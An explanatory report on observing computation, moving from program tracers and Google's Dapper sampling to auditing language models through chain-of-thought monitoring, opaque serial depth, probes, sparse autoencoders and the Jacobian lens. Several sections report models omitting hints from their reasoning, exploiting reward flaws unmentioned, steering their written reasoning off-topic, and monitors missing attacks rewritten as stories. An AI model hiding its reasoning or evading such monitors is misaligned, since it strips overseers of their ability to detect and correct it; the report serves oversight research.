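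A programmer can reduce this competition by compressing the trace before sending it, but Ronsse and colleagues note that compression takes processor time. Otherwise, the tracer has to slow the program down or drop records. Reichelt and colleagues found that one agent, Scouter, drops records. In tests with 100,000 calls, only 30 to 40% of the records showed up, because the agent's buffer held 2,048 entries. With a buffer of a million entries, 99% showed up, but the program took about 36 times as long. A second agent, Pinpoint, also lost records, for reasons that neither the researchers nor its developers could find. Both agents had seemed to cope unusually well with growing numbers of calls because they were losing records.

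### Recording a sample

Recording fewer events reduces all of these problems. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google did this for services that run on many machines. A single web search could involve thousands of servers. Dapper gives each request an identifying number that travels with it, and records a *span* for each piece of work, usually one server's call to another. The spans show which server called which and how long each call took. They leave out the contents of the messages for privacy.

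Creating and closing a span in Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds, similar to the time per call that Reichelt and colleagues measured 16 years later with different tools. Sigelman and colleagues tested how recording different shares of requests with Dapper affected web search's *latency* (how long a user waits for an answer) and *throughput* (how many requests the service handles per second).

| Share of requests recorded | Change in average latency | Change in throughput |
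|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The measurements had an experimental error of 2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput, so the effects in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. An engineer who looked only at throughput would have concluded that recording everything had almost no effect, although it made users wait 16% longer.

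Sampling lowers the average slowdown mainly because Dapper records only some requests. The recorded requests presumably still run more slowly than the rest, so engineers learn about the service from the requests that Dapper disturbed most.

Google's first version of Dapper recorded one request in 1,024 everywhere. Even at that rate, Google's clusters came to produce over a terabyte of trace data a day, more than Dapper's central store could take in, so Dapper discarded some of it on arrival. It converted each request's number into a value between 0 and 1 and kept the request only if the value was below a threshold. All the spans of a request share its number, so Dapper kept or dropped them all together.

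Sampling can miss rare events entirely. When Dapper traces one request in 1,024, an event that happens once has less than a 0.1% chance of being recorded. If it happens 1,000 times, Dapper still has a 38% chance of missing every instance, and this chance falls below 1% only after about 5,000 occurrences. Sigelman and colleagues say this seldom matters for a busy service, where anything worth noticing happens thousands of times. It matters more for a service with 30 requests a second, which would leave one trace every 34 seconds. Google therefore began to set a target number of traces per second for each program instead of a fixed share, so that services with little traffic could record every request.

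Sampling quiet services at a higher rate doesn't help to catch a single harmful request in a busy service, because that request is no more likely to be sampled than any other. A tracer could keep every request that meets some condition, but it would have to examine them all, and somebody would have to specify the condition in advance, as with the trigger on a chip.

### Leaving the tracer on

Another remedy is to always run the program with its tracer. Ronsse and colleagues recommend this if the overhead is low enough, even for software that customers already use, because every bug report can then include a trace. Programmers also don't have to wonder whether a fault would occur without the tracer, because the program never runs without it. A programmer who turns on the tracer only after a fault has occurred may never see that fault again. Ronsse and colleagues point out that this could happen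 even if the tracer had no overhead, because two runs of a concurrent program can differ.

Leaving the tracer on permanently slows the program for every user. The program also comes to depend on the tracer to work correctly. If the tracer's delays happen to keep two threads from updating the same data at once, a faster version of the tracer could cause a lost update that nobody has seen before.

Google ran Dapper in nearly all its production programs. A few teams turned it off because they worried about the overhead, but they all turned it back on after measuring how small it was. Dapper recorded only a sample of requests, and adding a note to a span took about 40 nanoseconds in a recorded request and 9 in an unrecorded one. A fault that depended on that difference could therefore be missing from the records.

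Hardware trace units avoid most of the disturbance to the program but take up chip area. Replay still depends on a recording, and making the recording disturbs the program as any other tracer would.

### When reading is harmless

The counter would reach 2 under any tracer if each thread took a lock before reading it and released the lock after writing. The tracer might still affect which thread went first. Orton's server shows that a tracer can also distort speed and the use of threads in a program whose answers are all correct. Gait's claim that a concurrent program without synchronisation errors has no probe effect is therefore right about results like the counter's, but wrong about speed and the use of threads.

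A program can also depend on timing without having a data race. Orton gives the example of video streaming software, which lowers the picture quality when data arrives too slowly. A tracer that slows either end of the connection could trigger this. It could also cause a timeout in any program that gives up on a request after a fixed time.

Testers can insert random delays into a concurrent program to see whether timing affects its results. If the results change, the program depends on timing and often has a fault. If they don't, timing may still matter, because two threads of just 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Checking the code to confirm that every use of the shared data happens under the same lock is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on a particular run.

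Reading is harmless only if the observer also copies the state without altering it, which Moore's experimenter couldn't do. Copying a value from ordinary memory doesn't change it, but some hardware registers reset to zero when software reads them, so a tracer that reads one erases a value the program needed.

If an observer can stop all the threads at the same instant, copy the memory and restart them, the threads' relative positions stay the same. Thread B would still read the counter 10 nanoseconds of running time after A, and the update would still be lost. The pause causes problems only if something outside the program depends on real time, such as another computer that may stop waiting for a reply before the copy is finished.

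## A language model's written reasoning as a report of its computation

Most of the latest language models write out some working, which developers call the *chain of thought*, before they answer. An auditor can read this text without adding a tracer. But the model produces each token through a far larger computation, and how much the tokens reveal about that computation depends on how the model produces them.

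### Seventeen bits out of ten million

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published. The model has 80 layers, each of which outputs a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Like most current language models, it is a *transformer*, and it writes each token like this:

1. The model looks up a list of 8,192 numbers that stands for the latest token in the text.
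2. The list goes through the 80 layers in turn. Each layer combines it with what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, does some more arithmetic and adds the result to the list. It also stores something for later tokens to use.
3. After the last layer, a sampler picks a token based on the model's scores. The token joins the text, and the model starts again from step 1.

The chosen token carries at most log2(128,000) bits, or about 17. If each number takes up 16 bits, the outputs of the layers at that step come to

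80 × 8,192 × 16 = 10,485,760 bits.

That is about 617,000 times as much, compared with a ratio of 64 to 1 for the 64-bit register. A full count would be higher, because each layer also computes 28,672 intermediate numbers.

As with the register, the ratio overstates the loss. Each layer adds its result to the list it received, so the outputs of neighbouring layers have a lot in common. An observer who has the weights can also recompute these outputs from the text, as in a replay.

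An auditor without the weights rarely needs all 10.5 million bits. She might want to know whether a model solved a problem itself or copied the answer from a file it wasn't supposed to open. That is a single bit, which easily fits in a chain of thought. The main obstacle here is that the model may not write it down, rather than the channel's rate.

### Why a model has to write some things down

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the channel from one token to the next is narrow for the model as well. Each layer's stored results remain available, but only to higher layers. When the model is working on a later token, layer 41 can use what layer 40 worked out for an earlier one, but layer 40 and the layers below it can't. The model doesn't store the output of the top layer, layer 80, at all. Only the chosen token goes back to the bottom of the network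 and passes through all 80 layers.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. A model has 80 layers, and each layer can do one step. After 80 steps the model has no layers left, so it has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. It has to do this at least 12 times before it finishes. If each intermediate result is an arbitrary ten-digit number, writing it down takes at least two tokens.

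This applies only if the task has no shortcut. If each of 1,000 steps adds 7, the model can multiply 7 by 1,000 instead. The model also doesn't have to write anything down for a task it can complete within its 80 layers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, argues for reading chains of thought on similar grounds. When a developer trains a model to reason at length, the text it writes can become part of its working memory. A reader then sees some of the values that the computation depends on, as well as any explanation the model gives.

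### Measuring what can stay unwritten

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network down into simple operations that each take at most two numbers. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points where the computation passes through something a person can read, such as a token.

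Operations that can happen at the same time count only once. Adding four numbers takes three additions, but the first two can happen together, so the depth is 2. Adding 8,192 numbers has a depth of only 13. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, for a depth of 2.
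- The second layer multiplies, adds up four products and applies the function again, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds up four products, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The formal definition uses the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, so the result doesn't depend on what an engineer calls a layer. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant table of answers could replace any computation.

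Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is 2.6 times as high. Doubling the text length adds 20 operations to the largest model's bound.

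Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for ordinary transformers with *L* layers, lists of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, with the logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

For the Llama model and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have made their models reason for longer mainly by letting them write more.

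### Designs that reason in vectors

Other designs reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues built a model that feeds its last layer's output back into its first layer along with the token. With Llama's dimensions, such a model would return 131,072 bits to its first layer at each step, in addition to the token's 17.

Models with a billion parameters, trained with the feedback on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. The feedback added less than 1% to the computation for each token. The model still writes ordinary text, so a reader might notice nothing unusual, but a long chain of steps no longer has to pass through that text.

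A *looped transformer*, a milder change, sends each token through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. The table applies the rules in Sheffield and colleagues' paper to a model with Llama's dimensions and a text of 131,072 tokens.

| Design | Longest unwritten chain of operations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 80 layers | 6,880 |
| Looped transformer that runs 40 of its 80 layers four times | 17,200 |
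| Last layer's output fed back over 1,000 tokens | 6,880,000 |

These figures depend on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts its text and revises it over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can read the intermediate drafts, and at 1.1 times if people can.

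Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material that people can understand and nobody has since turned them into a code for something else. Text that later training has garbled still counts as readable. This definition lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model, but a model with a low depth could still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

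The issue became a public dispute in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

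OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models OpenAI released just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Even that would be a small increase compared with the last row of the table.

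A model's depth is only an upper limit, and the model can learn to make better use of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that Astra can do tasks about ten times as long as before, measured by the time they take, without writing any reasoning. This increase doesn't translate directly into depth, but it suggests that a developer who tracked only the architecture could miss much of the change.

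### Planting a reason and looking for it

A model that has to write down its intermediate results can still leave out why it preferred one answer. Researchers usually can't tell what the real reason was, so they give the model a known reason to prefer a particular answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer or what looked like a leaked answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain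 the omissions.

Researchers trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let the models earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases. In five of the six set-ups, they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the hint test. It starts with questions that the model gets right on its own, adds a hint towards a wrong answer and counts only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If a model switches on 200 out of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 60 of those cases, its score is 60/200, or 30%. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

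Small choices like these may greatly affect the score. When *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on DeepSeek-R1, the model acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, 36 percentage points more than in the Anthropic study. The two models in the Anthropic study were only 14 points apart. A model's score on one hint test is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on another.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have selected "yes" before it wrote either. On the study's tests, models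 trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

These results don't contradict the argument about serial computation. Using a hint probably needs only a few layers, so the model doesn't have to write it down. Hint tests measure how often a model mentions a reason that it could have left out.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still contain what an auditor needs to know. Researchers therefore distinguish *faithfulness*, how well the text matches the model's real reasons, from *monitorability*, how well a monitor can detect something specific about the model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) accepts that no text can reflect every detail of a computation, and examines only whether a monitor can tell if a given attribute was a key factor in the answer.

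The paper reports that monitoring can fail even on tasks that the model can't do without a chain of thought. For example, a model that assesses loan applications may have to write out the arithmetic for an applicant's debts and income because it takes many steps. The applicant's surname could still change a close decision without appearing in the text, since that bias might need only one step.

OpenAI measured the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra with a suite of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025) and three tests of its own. In each test, Astra did a task, and then its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done. The question might be whether a hint affected the answer, which theorem Astra used in a proof, or whether it tried to cheat on a coding task. Depending on the test, the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final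 answer, or both.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negative cases.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap mostly closed in several tests, especially for longer chains.

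Two tests did not settle whether Astra's chain of thought reported its computation. In one, a patient's opinion was added to a health question. The opinion changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought for each answer seemed unrelated to the opinion. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of omission with their hints.

Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. In some tests the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the planted information more often. In others, the scores differed because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol, such as treating innocent reasoning as suspicious. A monitorability score therefore also depends on how well the monitor interprets what it reads.

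OpenAI also tested whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. It evidently didn't need written steps to answer the question, so the text didn't have to be about the question.

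OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do this when a task does require written reasoning. So far, that result supports the argument about serial computation.

The cause of Astra's lower monitorability is disputed. OpenAI is quite confident that its architecture doesn't explain why Astra has more control over its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Both could be right, because OpenAI's statement is about control, and most of the measured decline in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. Outsiders can't settle the question without architectural details that OpenAI hasn't published.

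OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on it. Outside auditors sometimes can't run the same tests because they can't read every model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

### Asking a model about its own state

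An auditor could also ask a model what is going on inside it. The answer might describe the model's state, or it might just be what a person would plausibly say. Researchers can tell which if they have altered the state themselves, because they then know the right answer.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. Find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as bread, by comparing the model's activations for that word with its activations for other words.
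2. Add the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in the 100 trials in which Lindsey had added nothing. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

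In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the pattern for that word into the model's activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal state, not only on the text. But anyone who can alter that state can also make the model give a false account of it.

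At these rates, an auditor couldn't use such questions to search for rare problems. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Suppose she questions a model in 10,000 conversations, and someone has altered its state in 10 of them. She can expect about 2 correct reports and might get up to 300 false ones. She would learn very little from a "no", because the model misses four out of five alterations.

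The experiment also used strong, artificial patterns for simple concepts. A model's answer about whether it is pursuing a hidden goal is harder to test, because a researcher would first have to know what such a goal looks like in the activations. Claude Opus 4.1 is more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

### How long the evidence may last

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues assess how this kind of evidence could decline. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

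Taylor and colleagues call the chain of thought the most informative signal available for monitoring, but say it is under significant pressure. It works because today's models happen to reason in text that people can read, and a change in training or design could end that. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight in general could get worse. For example, today's systems keep their memories as text, but future ones might store them as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that if a model can save unreadable notes and return to them later, its opaque serial depth has no upper limit.

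Taylor and colleagues think monitoring actions is necessary but not sufficient, and that methods for reading activations aren't mature enough to replace the chain of thought. Training a model against a monitor can change what the model writes, as a later case shows.

The report relies mostly on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed on important points. According to UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, one point of disagreement was whether designs that reason in vectors will become dominant at all. OpenAI's measurements of Astra four months later are consistent with the predicted decline, although most of the drop came from shorter text.

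There are also good reasons to expect written reasoning to remain useful. As long as models feed only tokens back into the bottom of the network, a task that needs enough sequential steps will leave a written trace, however capable the model is. Such tasks call for longer reasoning, and Astra's reasoning became easier to monitor as it got longer. Investigators can also read stored reasoning after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out how OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

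This argument has a gap, because a harmful act can be easy. Deleting a file or slightly favouring one answer may take very few steps, and models can do a growing number of steps without writing them down. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long, complicated plan than about a single bad decision.

Developers also have a commercial reason to change the design. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched the performance of ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models, so that outsiders would at least notice such a change. A company that keeps its architecture secret could give the depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

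## A language model's internal activations read directly

An auditor with white-box access can copy a model's activations as it runs without changing them, so she doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. The record is complete, but it contains far more data than she could ever read, and even storing it is difficult.

### Keeping every activation

Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining its Gemma 2 family of small open models, by running billions of tokens through the models and recording their activations. It recorded three points in every layer of the two smaller models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). For 8 billion tokens, the activations at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 110 terabytes, while the text itself would fit in 32 gigabytes at four bytes a token. In total, the project saved about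 22 petabytes (22,000 terabytes).

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the tools to every layer of five newer models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of the new tools read several layers together, so each training step needs data from all of those layers.

A busy commercial model would produce much more data. If a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama read and wrote a trillion tokens a day, the text would take up about 4 terabytes. At 16 bits a number, the outputs of its 80 layers would take up 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 exabytes (1.3 million terabytes) a day, enough to fill the space Gemma Scope needed in about 25 minutes. Saving the 28,672 intermediate numbers in each layer as well would bring the daily total to 5.9 exabytes. The trillion tokens is an assumption, but at a hundredth of that traffic the layer outputs alone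 would still come to 13 petabytes a day.

An observer with the weights can store only the text and recompute the activations when she needs them. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations instead, because they needed them repeatedly and keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once. But if storage is ten times cheaper than recomputing all the activations once, an auditor who expects to examine less than a tenth of the text saves money by recomputing only what she needs.

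In either case, she still has to interpret the numbers. The layer outputs for a 1,000-token answer contain 655 million of them, all unlabeled. She needs a summary short enough to read, preferably one the computer produces while the model is running. But whoever designs the summary decides what it includes, so she also has to know what it means when the summary shows nothing.

### Activation probes

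The smallest summary is an *activation probe*, a classifier that looks for one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. In its simplest form, it multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn + b

It then converts the score *s* into a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold τ:

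alarm if 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) > τ

If an activation has just three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which converts to 0.73. This is below a threshold of 0.9, so the probe does not flag the activation. Researchers find the weights by training on examples that people have labelled, and choose the threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept.

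A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A probe of this kind on one layer of the Llama model needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 70 billion. Running a second model of similar size as a monitor could double the cost of the service.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long requests were difficult because a probe scores every token and those scores are usually averaged. If 10 tokens in a request score 8 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.91 and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score would catch it, but then any one of the tokens in a harmless million-token request could cause a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers averaged the scores in each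 window of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest average.

The table compares these approaches with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as the monitor. The last two probes are small neural networks rather than plain weighted sums. The very long requests are mostly computer code, and many approach a million tokens. For the last column, another Gemini model rewrote attacks as stories.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, very long requests | Missed, short attacks | Missed, very long attacks | Missed, attacks as stories |
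|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 3.94% |
| Probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |

The window probe did as well as the language model on short attacks and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it missed twice as many of the attacks written as stories. Training a probe on very long requests also improved its results on them, but made training cost 22 times as much. These results come from test sets, not live traffic. Google has since used the findings in probes that monitor Gemini's users.

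Because attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If one request in 10,000 is a short attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. The probe catches about 91 of them and raises about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 is correct. Developers therefore use a probe as a first filter. When Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

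Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar two-stage system, with a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. With all monitors set to refuse 0.1% of a set of chatbot conversations, the probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier built on a smaller Claude model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used only separate models and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations.

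An auditor can use error rates like these to calculate how likely a request is to be an attack when a probe doesn't flag it. Suppose again that one request in 10,000 is an attack. If the window probe doesn't flag a short request, the chance that it is an attack falls to about 1 in 116,000. If the attackers write their requests as stories, the chance falls only to 1 in 23,000. If the averaging probe doesn't flag a very long request, the chance stays at about 1 in 10,000, because that probe misses 99% of such attacks.

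These figures hold only for attacks like the ones in the tests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting until something works. Their probes covered only users' messages, not the model's answers. A probe for cyberattacks gives no information about fraud.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require anyone to choose the property in advance. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called *features*, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. The first half, the encoder, turns a list *x* of *n* numbers into a much longer list *f* that consists almost entirely of zeros. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from it:

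f = cutoff(A x + a)

x̂ = D f + d

Here *A* and *D* are tables of weights, *a* and *d* are lists of constants, and each column of *D* is the pattern for one feature. The cutoff replaces any value below a learned threshold with zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

so the autoencoder pays a penalty of λ for every feature it uses.

For example, an activation of two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), might be encoded with a dictionary of three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two patterns at strengths 3.1 and 3.9 reproduce the activation exactly. The third pattern alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02. If λ is more than 0.02, using only the third pattern gives a lower total loss, so the autoencoder loses some detail by design.

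The autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 have about 16,000 to a million features, and their designers aimed for 10 to 150 active at a time. In an autoencoder with 262,144 features, identifying one takes 18 bits and recording its strength takes perhaps 16 more, so 100 active features take 3,400 bits. The output of one Llama layer takes 131,072 bits.

Researchers still have to work out what each feature means. McDougall and colleagues used a language model for this. They gave it texts that activated a feature and texts that didn't, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. They then tested whether a model could use the explanation to predict which other texts would activate the feature. Features that were active less often were generally easier to explain. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), a feature for online scams responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" in an email.

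Autoencoders take much more computation to run than probes. For one Llama layer and 262,144 features, the encoder needs 2.1 billion multiplications per token, about 3% of what the model needs. Encoding all 80 layers would take about 172 billion, or two and a half times what the model needs. That may be reasonable for an investigation, but it would be a lot of computation for monitoring every conversation.

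### How much survives the rewriting

To test an autoencoder, researchers can replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt versions, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The usual measure is the model's *loss*. If the loss rises by 0.1, the probability the model gives to the correct token typically falls by about 10%.

How much of a model's behaviour survives depends on the layer, the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six of the Gemma Scope autoencoders had reconstruction errors from about 0.12 to 0.30, where 0 is a perfect copy. On the same layer, the larger dictionaries had lower errors. McDougall and colleagues found that allowing more active features improved accuracy without making the features much harder to interpret.

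An error of a given size can also do more harm in some places than in others. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing a whole layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than doing the same for one of the layer's parts, even though the autoencoders captured roughly the same share of the variation in both. They suggest that this is because later layers get all their information about earlier ones through the layer's output, whereas each part adds only a small amount to it. An autoencoder that captures 80% of the variation in a model's activations therefore doesn't necessarily capture 80% of what the model does.

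Autoencoders also reconstruct the first tokens of a text more easily than later ones, so *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) left out the first 200 tokens of each text when it studied what autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues didn't train their autoencoders on the markers at the start and end of a text. Another set of tools, Qwen Scope, leaves out unusually large activations, though the cutoff isn't specified. An observer has no particular reason to trust these tools on data their designers excluded.

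An inactive scam feature may mean that the model isn't representing a scam. It may also mean that the dictionary lacks a feature for that type of scam, that the feature's label is misleading, or that the pattern is present but just below the cutoff. McDougall and colleagues say that smaller autoencoders completely miss some features that larger ones capture. Concepts that were rare in the training text are probably more likely to be missing, and these could include the unusual behaviour an auditor is most worried about.

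Unlike a probe, an autoencoder lets a researcher measure how much of an activation it fails to capture, by subtracting the rebuilt activation from the original. A large remainder shows that the list of features describes that activation poorly, although it doesn't show what is missing.

### Turning activations into words

With an autoencoder, researchers have to find names for the features after training. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published a method that produces words directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. It works like this:

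1. Take the activation at one layer and one token, and calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would affect the model's last layer, at that token and at all later ones.
2. Do this at many positions in 1,000 texts and average the results. This gives one table, *J*, for each layer.
3. To read an activation *h*, multiply it by *J*. Then apply the model's own final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary.
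4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

As a formula, with *W* for the weights of the final step,

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

where *norm* adjusts the scale and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. In a single text, a pattern may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts picks out the patterns that generally make the model more likely to say the word, either immediately or later on.

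Gurnee and colleagues tried this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials. A swap provides better evidence than a probe, because a probe may detect information that the model contains but never uses.

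The lens also showed several steps of a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The model wrote only the answer, without a chain of thought showing the intermediate results.

### A tenth of the activity

At any moment, about 25 of the lens's word patterns are active above chance. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The patterns are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers they are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly show the next token. With a vocabulary the size of Llama's, naming 25 words takes only 425 bits.

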